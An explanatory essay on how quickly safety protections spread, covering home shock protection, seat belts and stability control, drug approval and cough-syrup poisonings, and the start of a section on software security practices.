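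Comparing new and old homes is a fairly good test of whether protection spreads faster when it is built in. The device and the danger are the same in both, but the buyer of a new house gets the protection automatically, while the owner of an old one has to think of it, pay for it and perhaps find an electrician.

Even homes that count as protected may be only partly protected. The code did not require GFCIs near kitchen sinks until 1987 or near laundry sinks until 2005, so a house built in 1980 could meet the code of its day with none in the kitchen. The devices can also fail, so CPSC tells owners to test them at least monthly.

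### Did the device save those lives?

Electrocutions in the United States fell 78%, from an average of about 1,101 a year in 1971 to 1980 to about 246 a year in 2011 to 2020. The population grew by about half over that time, so the risk to each person fell by roughly 85%. The Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI) advertises a drop of 81% since ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs) entered homes, which matches a comparison of 1968 with 2015, the best year in its series. From 1968 to 2020, the drop is 76%.

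It is uncertain how much of this decline is due to GFCIs. ESFI separates deaths involving consumer products, such as hairdryers and power tools, from the rest, many of which presumably happen at work or involve power lines. By 2001, deaths involving consumer products were 63% below their 1970s average, and other deaths were 57% below theirs. The gap should be much larger if household GFCIs were the main cause, which suggests that broader changes also contributed. Better-insulated appliances, safer working practices and quicker emergency care are all plausible causes, and GFCIs on building sites may have prevented some of the deaths not involving consumer products.

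The figures after 2001 can't settle the question. Recorded deaths from consumer products fell from 180 in 2001 to 60 in 2002, while total electrocutions barely changed, from 441 to 432. The drop is much more likely to reflect a change in how officials classified deaths than a sudden improvement in appliances, so ESFI's claim of a 95% drop in consumer-product deaths is hard to trust.

GFCIs have probably saved many lives, since their mechanism is well understood and they protect against a common kind of fatal shock. CPSC estimates that proper GFCI protection could prevent 47% of the electrocutions that still occur, or about 117 of the 249 deaths in 2020.

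### Countries that got electricity recently

About 92% of the world's people had access to electricity in 2024. In India, the largest country to have connected many of its homes recently, the share rose from roughly 60% in 2000 to nearly 100% today.

Indian police record more than 10,000 electrocution deaths in a typical recent year, or at least 7 per million people. The United States had about 5 per million in the 1970s and fewer than 1 per million in 2020. On this rough measure, India is more than fifty years behind. The comparison makes Indian household wiring look worse than it is, because the deaths include people killed by overhead lines and farm pumps, whom a bathroom GFCI would not have saved.

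India has had detailed national electricity rules since at least 1956, so a lack of rules can't explain its deaths from electricity. Weak enforcement is a more likely cause, but national totals are poor evidence for it because they combine deaths in homes that no inspector ever visited, deaths in homes that passed inspection and later acquired unsafe extensions, and deaths from cables brought down by storms.

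## How long did safety features take to reach most cars and most countries?

Cars don't last nearly as long as houses, so a device built into new cars should reach most cars on the road sooner than shock protection reached American homes. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers out of skids, was available on most American vehicles within about a dozen years of becoming compulsory. Every new American car had seat belts by 1968, but only about one driver in nine wore one in the early 1980s.

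### From Volvo's belt to the 1968 rule

Cars were common in the United States long before seat belts were. In 1929 the country had about 23 million cars for roughly 30 million households, and by the 1960 census nearly four in five households had a car. Ford and Chrysler first offered lap belts as an option on some 1956 models, according to Kahane (2015) in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, an evaluation for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

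A lap belt keeps people inside the car, but in a head-on crash the upper body can still fold forward over it. A three-point belt also holds the chest. Volvo made three-point belts standard in the front seats of its Swedish cars in 1959 and its American ones in 1963. Kahane estimates that lap belts cut the risk of death in the front seats of cars by 27%. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 45% for three-point belts.

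The states acted before the federal government. Wisconsin required front lap belts in new cars in 1961, and by 1964 about half the states required belts or anchorages for them. Congress passed a national vehicle safety act in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The first federal belt requirement took effect on 1 January 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced its belt. By then American manufacturers had been fitting front lap belts to all their new cars for about three years, so the rule's main effect at first was to add a shoulder strap to most new cars.

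### Fitting a belt and wearing it

Most people did not wear the belts. The shoulder strap in American cars was a separate piece, and only 15 to 25% of the people who fastened the lap belt also used it. From September 1973, new cars had to combine the two in a single three-point belt, with a reel that let the wearer lean forward but locked in a crash. New cars also needed an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock, and the government dropped the requirement in October 1974.

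The figures up to 2012 in this table are from Kahane, and the last is from NHTSA.

| Year | Front-seat belt use | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 19% | Belts compulsory in new cars for eight years |
| 1982 | 11% | No state required adults to wear them |
| 1984 | 14% | New York's law took effect in December |
| 1987 | 42% | Laws in 29 states |
| 1991 | 51% | |
| 1994 | 58% | Laws in 49 states by the following year |
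| 2000 | 71% | |
| 2012 | 86% | |
| 2025 | 91.3% | Every state except New Hampshire |

Until 1991, observers counted only drivers, in 19 cities, while the later figures come from a national sample that includes front passengers. The change of method probably matters little, because separate state surveys show a similar rise between 1991 and 1994.

Seat belt use reached half of drivers 23 years after belts became compulsory in new cars. Manufacturers and drivers adopted belts separately and for different reasons. A manufacturer fitted belts once for each car, and a regulator could check that it had. A driver had to decide whether to wear one on every trip, usually with nobody watching, and nearly every trip ended safely with or without it.

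Laws requiring people to wear seat belts quickly raised belt use, which tripled between 1984 and 1987, mostly in cars that had carried belts for years. Kahane finds no other abrupt improvement in the safety of American vehicles in half a century. Carmakers helped to bring the laws about. In July 1984 the government ordered them to start fitting air bags or automatic belts, but promised to cancel the order if states with two thirds of the population made belt-wearing compulsory, so they lobbied for belt laws. Too few states passed laws that met the conditions, and the order stayed in force.

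Stricter enforcement seems to raise belt use a little. In 2025 belt use was 91.9% in states where police can stop a car solely because someone is unbelted, and 88.7% in other states. Regional habits could explain some of that difference. Belt use is lower in the back seat, at 84.0%, according to NHTSA.

People who still don't wear seat belts are at unusually high risk. In 2024 they made up 8.8% of front-seat occupants in daytime traffic but 39.7% of those killed in the daytime, which implies that they died at nearly seven times the rate of belted occupants. A belt that cuts the risk of death by 45% would explain less than a twofold difference. Most of the rest is presumably due to how they drive, since people who don't wear belts also tend to have worse crashes. The 91% rate of belt use therefore overstates how much of the danger belts now cover.

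### A device that works without the driver

Stability control requires no decision from the driver after the car is bought. Sensors track the angle of the steering wheel, the speed of each wheel and how fast the car is rotating. If the car turns more sharply than the driver is steering, it has begun to skid. In a left-hand bend, the system then briefly brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back towards the intended path. It can also reduce engine power. Webb (2025) explains in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* that drivers often don't notice the system has acted.

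Sources disagree slightly about when sales began. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body that American insurers fund, dates the feature to the 1995 model year in *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), while Kahane dates it to 1997, when Mercedes-Benz offered it on its most expensive cars.

Kahane measured the effect in models that had switched from having no stability control to having it as standard, comparing the three model years on either side of the switch. To account for how much people drove each group of cars, he counted fatal crashes on dry roads in which another driver was at fault, since stability control should make little difference to those. The older cars had 353 fatal crashes that began with a rollover and 1,437 of these control crashes. The newer cars had 98 and 986, so the ratio fell by 60%. For pickups, vans and sport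 utility vehicles, it fell by 74%.

Other fatal crashes involving a single vehicle, mostly vehicles running off the road into something solid, fell by 31% for cars and 45% for the larger vehicles. Webb, who also counted non-fatal crashes, found that stability control reduced the risk of a rollover crash by 47.7%.

Carmakers fitted electronic stability control to only 7.4% of the vehicles they sold in the 2003 model year. In April 2007, NHTSA published a rule that required it on 55% of vehicles for the 2009 model year and on all of them for 2012. Manufacturers moved faster than the rule required, and over 80% of new pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles had the system in 2009. But fewer than a quarter of new cars had it in 2007, and inexpensive models got it last, so the rule probably made the most difference to people who bought those models.

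### Waiting for old cars to go

HLDI estimates how common each feature is by matching equipment lists to registration records, and projects future figures from the rate at which cars of each age leave the road. Stability control was standard or optional on 7% of registered vehicles in 2004 and 80% in 2023. HLDI expects it to reach 95% in 2034, 39 years after it first appeared and about 22 years after the deadline for new vehicles to have it. These figures slightly overstate how many vehicles have the system, because they include every vehicle on which it was optional, even if the buyer didn't choose it.

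An older HLDI forecast, reported in Automotive Fleet, put the wait at 34 years. People are keeping their cars longer, which may partly explain why the estimate has grown. The average American passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, about 10% older than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council.

Newer features are spreading at a similar pace. Automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when the driver fails to react to an obstacle, first appeared in the 2006 model year. HLDI estimates that 28% of registered vehicles had it in 2023 and that 95% will have it by 2045, again 39 years after its introduction. The forecast accounts for carmakers' voluntary promise to make the feature standard on most new vehicles by 2022.

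Stability control still did much better than belts had at the same stage. Twelve years after it became compulsory on all new vehicles, about four fifths of the vehicles on the road offered it, whereas only about one driver in nine wore a belt twelve years after belts became compulsory. This is good evidence that protection spreads faster when it is built in and needs no action from the user, although the two devices differ in other ways, such as some people finding belts uncomfortable.

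### Counting the lives saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). The estimated number of lives saved per year rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people used lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012.

To estimate how many deaths were prevented, Kahane first needs to know how well each device works. Comparing belted and unbelted people exaggerates the benefit of belts, because careful drivers buckle up more and have milder crashes, so he compares two people in the same car. In fatal crashes of older cars where neither the driver nor the front passenger wore a belt, 18,990 drivers and 20,707 passengers died, a ratio of 0.917. Where only the driver wore a lap belt, 177 drivers and 274 passengers died,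 a ratio of 0.646. The belt therefore cut the driver's risk of death by 1 − 0.646/0.917, or about 30%. Averaging this result with three similar comparisons, two of them for passengers, gives 27%.

Kahane then combines the devices' effects. If 1,000 unbelted drivers died in head-on collisions in cars built to 1960 standards, steering columns that collapse on impact would have reduced the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts would have prevented 42% of the remaining deaths, leaving 510, and air bags 25.3% of those still left, leaving 381. To estimate lives saved, he works backwards from actual deaths. If 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in cars with all three devices, he infers that 1,000 would have died without them, so the devices saved 619.

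Safer vehicles were only part of the improvement. The death rate for occupants of cars and light trucks fell 81%, from about 4.3 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 0.8 in 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to the vehicles and belt use, and a 57% reduction to everything else, such as better roads, better emergency care and fewer young drivers. Multiplying the remaining risks (0.44 × 0.43) leaves about 19% of the 1960 risk, which matches the 81% fall.

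A newer and larger NHTSA estimate, in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, is that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion, including the fuel that cars burn to carry the extra weight. They attribute 63% of the net benefit to federal requirements and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA is judging its own rules, and nobody can know exactly what carmakers would have done without them. But the benefits would have to be overstated by a factor of about 17 before the costs exceeded them.

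### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman published an objection that people still raise against safety rules of every kind. He argued that drivers accept some danger to arrive sooner. If a seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill them, speeding becomes less risky for them, so they will speed more. Some of the extra crashes will kill pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect. Economists now call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

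Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the American death rate before federal regulation, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers. He projected it over the first years of regulation, up to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new devices, but he found that actual deaths were about as high as his model predicted. His figures over time suggested that fewer occupants and more pedestrians had died, as his theory implied, but comparisons between states did not show the same pattern.

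Peltzman was probably looking too early. Few cars had the new equipment in 1972, and few drivers wore belts. On Kahane's index, the average vehicle on the road in 1975 was still less than 10% safer than one from 1955, so removing the devices would have raised deaths by at most 11%, well short of the 20% he was looking for. Driving conditions were also changing quickly, as new motorways opened and the large post-war generation learned to drive, so a saving of that size would have been hard to see in national totals.

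Later growth in belt use was a better test, because the effect should have been much larger. To cancel out a 45% reduction in the risk of dying in a crash, drivers would have to crash about 82% more often. Kahane's estimates can't show whether they did, because they compare two people in the same crash and so leave out any change in how often crashes occur. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) instead used differences in when states adopted belt laws. They found that the laws reduced deaths among car occupants, and that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise significantly. The reduction in occupant deaths was smaller than NHTSA had estimated, perhaps because the worst drivers were the least likely to obey.

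A study of antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, gave Peltzman's argument more support. In the 1980s, researchers followed a fleet of Munich taxis, some with the new brakes and some without, for about three years. The taxis with antilock brakes had just as many accidents as those without. Observers who rode along without knowing which type of taxi they were in recorded sharper cornering in the ones with antilock brakes.

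Stability control uses much of the same hardware, and its benefits persisted in everyday driving. Kahane compared actual crashes, so his results already include the effects of any extra risks that owners took, and he found no significant change in fatal collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Newer driver-assistance features also seem to bring a net benefit. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that crash reductions grew as Mazda combined more of these features in its cars, although the study didn't look at driving behaviour directly.

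Risk compensation seems to be real, but it usually offsets only part of a safety feature's benefit. It was strong in the Munich taxis, perhaps because professional drivers could feel what the antilock brakes did and learned to exploit them. Most people never discover what extra risks stability control would let them take without crashing.

### Ratings for what buyers can't see

Buyers can see whether a car has seat belts, but not whether its frame will hold together in a crash. NHTSA began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s to help them compare models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, HLDI's sister organisation, says it started its own tests in 1995 to push carmakers beyond the federal standards. In its first test, 40% of the car's front end hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour.

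No law requires a good rating in this test, but 64% of all American vehicles had one 23 years after the test began, according to Automotive Fleet. The pace is similar to that of stability control, which HLDI had expected to reach half of vehicles after 20 years with a federal rule requiring it. The comparison is rough, since a rating covers a car's whole structure and some cars would have done well in the test anyway. Still, it suggests that an independent test can achieve some of what a regulation does when buyers and insurers pay attention to it.

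Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 the institute added a harder crash test, in which only the outer quarter of the car on the driver's side hits the barrier, and carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver's side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. The institute then began to rate that side too.

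### Across borders

About 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year, according to WHO's *Global status report on road safety 2023*. WHO also finds that the death rate per person is about three times as high in low-income countries as in high-income ones, even though low-income countries have only about 1% of the world's motor vehicles. Weak vehicle rules can't explain all of that difference, because more than half of the dead are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

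PAHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* reports that only 35 countries, fewer than a fifth of UN members, have laws covering all the key vehicle safety features, such as advanced braking. WHO's 2018 report counted 40 countries that applied at least seven of eight priority UN vehicle rules. The two counts use different lists, so the drop probably doesn't mean that countries repealed anything, but the counts show little sign of rapid progress. Even fewer countries, just six, have laws on behaviour that meet WHO's standard for all of speeding, drink-driving, helmets, seat belts and child seats.

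A country can apply the UN rules without its own crash laboratory, because under a 1958 agreement, a government that adopts one of the rules accepts cars that another participating government has approved. The bigger obstacles are probably the price of better cars, resistance from local manufacturers and weak enforcement.

Where no rule requires safety features, carmakers have often sold cars with less protection. In 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity that promotes crash testing worldwide, tested the basic Volkswagen Polo sold in India. It had no air bags and scored zero stars out of five for protecting adults, while the version with two air bags scored four. The comparison is unusually clear because both versions had the same structure, so the difference came from equipment that Volkswagen already had and could easily fit. Volkswagen withdrew the basic version. India began to require crash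 tests for new models in 2017.

In 2020 Global NCAP crashed a new Nissan pickup from South Africa into a used Nissan pickup from Europe, built in 2015. It concluded that the driver of the new African truck would probably have died, while the driver of the used European one would probably have walked away. The African truck was from an older generation that Nissan still sold as new in a market that allowed it, rather than a current design with parts removed.

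### Second-hand safety

Many countries get most of their cars used. The UN Environment Programme found in 2020 that the European Union, Japan and the United States had exported 14 million used cars, vans and other light vehicles between 2015 and 2018. About 80% went to low- and middle-income countries, and more than half to Africa. Around two thirds of the 146 countries the programme studied had weak or very weak rules on importing used vehicles.

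The trade in used vehicles brings safety features to countries that never required them, but late. The United States required stability control on every new car starting with the 2012 model year. A car from that year, exported when it was 15 years old, would reach its new country in 2027. By then, parts may have worn out or gone missing. Dutch inspectors who examined used vehicles bound for Africa found that most lacked a valid roadworthiness certificate.

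Some countries limit the age of the cars they import. Kenya, for example, bans imports of cars more than eight years old. These limits bring in newer equipment and reduce pollution, but they also raise prices, so some buyers will settle for a motorcycle or a cheap new car. The Nissan test suggests that a cheap new car can be more dangerous than a used one, unless the country also sets safety standards for new vehicles.

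## Why do medicines reach some countries before the means to check them?

American drug companies need the government's agreement to sell a new medicine, whereas carmakers can certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards. Since 1938, drug companies have had to submit evidence that a medicine is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to submit evidence that it works. The laws that set these requirements each followed a disaster. The first disaster was caused by diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. It was still killing children in India in 2025, because medicines have spread around the world much faster than the laboratories and inspectors needed to check them.

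### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. According to the FDA, the American drug regulator, the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company began production at once.

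In 1937, a medicine sold as an elixir killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*. The law did not require toxicity tests before sale. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the company's only offence was calling the product an elixir, a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

By then, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, says the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, so the deaths probably hastened a law that was coming anyway. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, less than a year after the poisonings.

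The new law's weakness was that a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within sixty days. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that when Kelsey, a pharmacologist, joined the agency in 1960, it had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers to handle all the country's new drugs. One of her first assignments was thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Canada and 20 European and African countries, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey thought the company had not shown that the drug was safe, though she did not necessarily think it was dangerous. She kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

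Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, but the FDA links only 17 American births to it. US regulation still had a gap, because clinical trials needed no approval and about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in what the company called a clinical trial.

Congress was again already considering a bill, and Senator Estes Kefauver added provisions to prevent another disaster like thalidomide. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The law required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to report serious side effects after it went on sale. It also ended approval by default. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

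### What approval before sale changed

Once new drugs required FDA approval, companies could not legally sell them in the United States before they passed review. A required car part reaches the whole fleet only as old cars leave the road, but a drug that fails review never goes on sale.

The FDA also had to check whether drugs already on sale worked, because it had approved thousands of products between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had dealt with nearly all of the 3,443 products under review and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Removing the ineffective older drugs therefore took more than two decades, about as long as stability control took to reach most American cars.

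Approval is also weak evidence that any particular bottle was made correctly. A regulator approves a recipe and a factory, but the factory can still fill a batch with the wrong ingredient. Catching that requires repeated tests and inspections for as long as the medicine is on sale.

### The drug lag

Requiring approval before sale closes the safety gap partly by making patients wait for new drugs. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost. He fitted a model to the number of new drugs introduced each year before the 1962 law and projected it forward. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, close to the earlier average, but only about 16 a year appeared between 1963 and 1970. He concluded that the law had kept few useless drugs off the market and cost consumers the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

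William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain over roughly the same period. He found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States, and he called the American delay the "drug lag". Critics of the FDA also had a good explanation for it. An official who approves a harmful drug will face identifiable victims, while the people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists, so a cautious official will tend to wait too long.

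The American law may not explain the whole fall in the number of new drugs, which began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. On that comparison, the law might account for a halving of research productivity, and something else for the rest. Peltzman also counts every drug that failed to appear as a loss, although the review of older products suggests that many of the earlier drugs did nothing. Britain's earlier access to new drugs also did some harm. Practolol, a heart drug that American critics of the delay had wanted, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

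The best evidence came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. Reviews became much faster, and the FDA still required evidence. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the extra speed saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. By the 2000s the lag had reversed. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that 64% of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe between 2001 and 2010 reached the American market first.

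Peltzman and Wardell were right that delay kills people, but much of the delay seems to have come from too few reviewers, which more funding could fix. Review times leave out the years that companies spend on trials, so the total harm from the 1962 law is still uncertain.

### New drugs arrive late, old ones arrive unchecked

Companies are often slow to sell new drugs abroad. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005) followed 85 new drugs in 25 large markets during the 1990s and found that only 55% of possible launches took place. The United States got 73 of the drugs and Japan 13. Countries where companies could expect low prices or small sales got fewer drugs and got them later, partly because a low price in one country can lower prices in others. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016) studied 642 drugs in 76 countries and also found that price controls delayed launches, while stronger patents sped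 them up.

Poorer countries wait even longer for medicines. Ahonkhai and colleagues (2016) estimated that products were usually approved in sub-Saharan Africa four to seven years after their first submission to a regulator, generally in a rich country. A strict regulator elsewhere has already checked these drugs well before they reach the region.

Regulators can approve medicines faster by using each other's work. The World Health Organization's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days. Zimbabwe later approved it in 18. Both relied on assessments by regulators that the WHO lists as trustworthy.

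Most medicines that reach a country before anyone there can check them are old and cheap, such as antibiotics, malaria tablets and cough syrups. Hundreds of companies make them, no patent holder protects the brand, and a foreign regulator's approval of the original drug doesn't show whether a copy from another factory is sound.

### How many countries can check

WHO grades national drug regulators on four maturity levels. Level 1 means a country has some parts of a regulatory system, and level 3 means the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated. WHO counted 50 countries at level 3 or above in 2018 and 62 by the end of 2025, about a third of its 194 members. At that pace, the other 132 would need nearly 80 more years to reach level 3.

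Africa has moved faster from a low start. The number of regulators at level 3 in WHO's African region, which excludes Egypt, rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025, according to WHO (2025). Ethiopia reached level 3 later in 2025, and Mozambique became the tenth country on the continent to do so in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). Kazakhstan became the first in Central Asia in April 2026, according to WHO (2026). But the levels rate regulators, and a country with a respectable regulator can still have poor control over hundreds of small factories.

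### How many medicines are bad

The usual estimate is that about one medicine in ten in poorer countries is substandard or falsified. A substandard medicine is a genuine product that fails its quality specifications, and a falsified one carries deliberately false information about its contents or origin. The estimate comes from a WHO review of 100 papers and a database, published between 2007 and 2016, covering 48,218 samples from 88 countries. In low-income countries, 1,166 of 11,156 samples failed (10.5%), and in middle-income countries, 3,906 of 36,884 failed (10.6%).

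The evidence for a global figure is weak. Some researchers chose shops at random, while others bought what was convenient. Malaria drugs and antibiotics made up 64.5% of the samples, and some tests could detect an ingredient but not measure its amount. The review also found only 178 samples from rich countries, far too few for a comparison with poorer ones.

A survey in Indonesia suggests that such studies can overstate the problem. For *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*, Pisani, Rahmawati and colleagues (2024) sent trained shoppers to randomly chosen pharmacies, markets and websites, and collected samples from hospitals and clinics. Of 1,274 samples of five medicines, 8.2% failed at least one laboratory test. But buying one box of each brand gives rarely sold brands as much weight as popular ones. When the researchers reweighted the samples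 to match each product's share of national sales, the failure rate fell to 4.4%. Most failures were also narrow. With the same weighting, only 0.5% of medicines missed the permitted limits by more than ten percentage points.

Nobody has shown that the same correction applies everywhere, but if it did, WHO's estimate of 10.5% would fall to about 5.6%. Some places are probably much worse than Indonesia. A meta-analysis of medicines for malaria and for mothers and young children in Africa gives its finding in its title, *Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa*.

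Estimates of the resulting deaths are even less certain. The WHO study reports a model in which bad antibiotics cause about 72,000 deaths from childhood pneumonia a year, but this figure is based on the assumptions that a tenth of antibiotics are bad and that taking a bad one doubles a sick child's risk of dying. If only 1% are bad, the figure falls below 9,000.

Pisani and colleagues also say they could not afford to test for impurities. Their shoppers finished work in April 2022. A few months later, Indonesian children began dying from an impurity in syrups. The survey did not cover those syrups, and its tests would have missed the impurity even if it had.

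### Counting side effects

Some harms appear only after a drug is in wide use, so regulators also collect reports from doctors, companies and patients. After the thalidomide disaster, WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968 with ten countries. By December 2025 it had 182 members and a shared database of 44.7 million reports.

Almost every country has therefore adopted the practice, but some barely use it. Of the 3.2 million reports received in 2025, 52% came from the Americas. The African region, with about 15% of the world's people, sent 82,059, or 2.6%. People in poorer countries take fewer medicines, which explains part of the gap, and some places may send more reports simply because companies there must file them. Still, a new side effect that mainly affects African patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

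### Diethylene glycol again

The solvent in Massengill's elixir resembles glycerine and propylene glycol, the harmless solvents manufacturers normally use in syrups. It costs less than half as much as propylene glycol, according to Medical Brief's *WHO alert after more contaminated Indian cough syrups detected*. Suppliers have repeatedly passed it off as one of these harmless solvents, sometimes along with a related poison, ethylene glycol. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks of poisoning since 1937.

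Most figures in this table are from WHO. The Uzbek figure is from prosecutors, the Cameroonian figure is from Medical Brief's *Cameroon children's deaths linked to toxic cough syrup*, and the last is from South First's *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups* (2025).

| Outbreak | Reported deaths | Origin of the syrup |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2008–09 | at least 84 | Local |
| India, 2019 | at least 12 | Local |
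| The Gambia, 2022 | more than 70 | India |
| Indonesia, 2022 | about 203 | Local |
| Uzbekistan, 2022 | 68 | India |
| Cameroon, 2023 | 6 | India, under a false English label |
| India, 2025 | 23 | Local |

The true numbers are probably higher. The first symptoms look like the illness the syrup was meant to treat, so parents may keep giving it until the child's kidneys fail.

A standard laboratory test, gas chromatography, would have caught all of these. It heats a small sample into vapour and separates the ingredients to measure how much of each is present. The limit for diethylene glycol is 0.10%. The syrup in Cameroon contained as much as 28.6%, according to Legalbrief's *WHO issues cough syrup alert*, so even a crude test would have detected it. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials* describes cheaper methods that inspectors could use outside a laboratory.

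Suppose a drum holds 200 litres of solvent and the solvent makes up a fifth of the syrup. One drum then fills 10,000 bottles of 100 millilitres, and a $100 laboratory test adds one cent to each. If genuine propylene glycol costs $2 a litre, a supplier who substitutes something at half the price gains $200 a drum, or two cents a bottle. These prices are illustrative, but the test would have to cost many times more to affect the price of a syrup much.

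### Why nobody ran the test

The Indonesian manufacturers relied on a label. TimesLIVE's *WHO warns about falsified cough syrup ingredients seized in Pakistan* (2024) reports that one supplier had put false Dow Thailand labels on drums of ethylene glycol and sold them to a distributor for use in medicines. A manufacturer that trusts the paperwork saves the price of a test, and the paperwork is nearly always right. When it is false, the supplier profits and the children who take the medicine are harmed.

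When children in The Gambia fell ill with acute kidney injury between June and September 2022, the country had no laboratory that could test the suspect medicines. Officials had to send the syrups to Ghana, France and Switzerland, according to *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*. WHO issued its alert on 5 October. Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023) describe the investigation in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*.

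Uzbekistan did require imported medicines to pass a test. Prosecutors there told a court that the head of the importing company had paid officials about $33,000 to skip the test. He denied that the money was a bribe.

India also had testing rules. After the earlier deaths abroad, it required government-approved laboratories to test cough syrups before export from June 2023, but not syrups for its own market. Domestic manufacturers were supposed to test their ingredients themselves, and after the 2025 deaths the national regulator said its inspectors had found companies that did not test every batch. The maker of Coldrif, the syrup linked to most of the deaths, had held a state licence since 2011, according to RAPS's *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrup*. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025) records that WHO picked up reports of the illness on 30 September and that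 India confirmed the contamination on 8 October.

Expense and technical difficulty explain little of the delay in checking medicines. The Maldives, with about half a million people, found ethylene glycol in a Pakistani allergy syrup during a routine check in November 2023, and Australia's regulator confirmed the result. The Express Tribune reported no known injuries, although products from the same company had also reached Belize, Fiji and Laos. Early in 2024, Pakistan's regulator found contaminated solvent in drums with false Dow labels. In both countries, someone was responsible for testing and did it before any child was known to have fallen ill.

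*Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (Ensegundos.do, 2026) reports that India tightened its rules again in June 2026 by restricting cough syrup sales to licensed pharmacies, a change aimed particularly at villages. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026), published about two weeks later, describes delayed accountability and legal loopholes in the cases of three Indian manufacturers. The restriction may reduce careless use of the syrups, but a licensed pharmacist can't detect diethylene glycol in a sealed bottle any better than a village shopkeeper can.

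## Why do some software security practices spread in years and others take decades?

A software company can copy a security fix at almost no cost and send it to every customer overnight, so security practices can spread faster than stability control or shock protection, which had to wait for old cars and houses to be replaced. Encrypted web connections went from under 30% of page loads to around 80% in about five years. But owners have cryptographically signed only about 7% of the world's domain names, nearly thirty years after engineers published a way to do it.

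The table compares five practices. The HTTPS figures are from ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, and the figure for signed domains is from CircleID, an internet industry site. The others come from Apple; Okta, which manages logins for employers; and a 2024 report by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners. The percentages measure different things, so they support only a rough ranking.

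| Practice | Available since | Who does the work | Recent adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) | 1994 | Website owners | About 80% of page loads worldwide, 95% in the US (2025) |
| Automatic updates | About 2000 | Software makers | 82% of iPhones on the latest system nine months after release (2025) |
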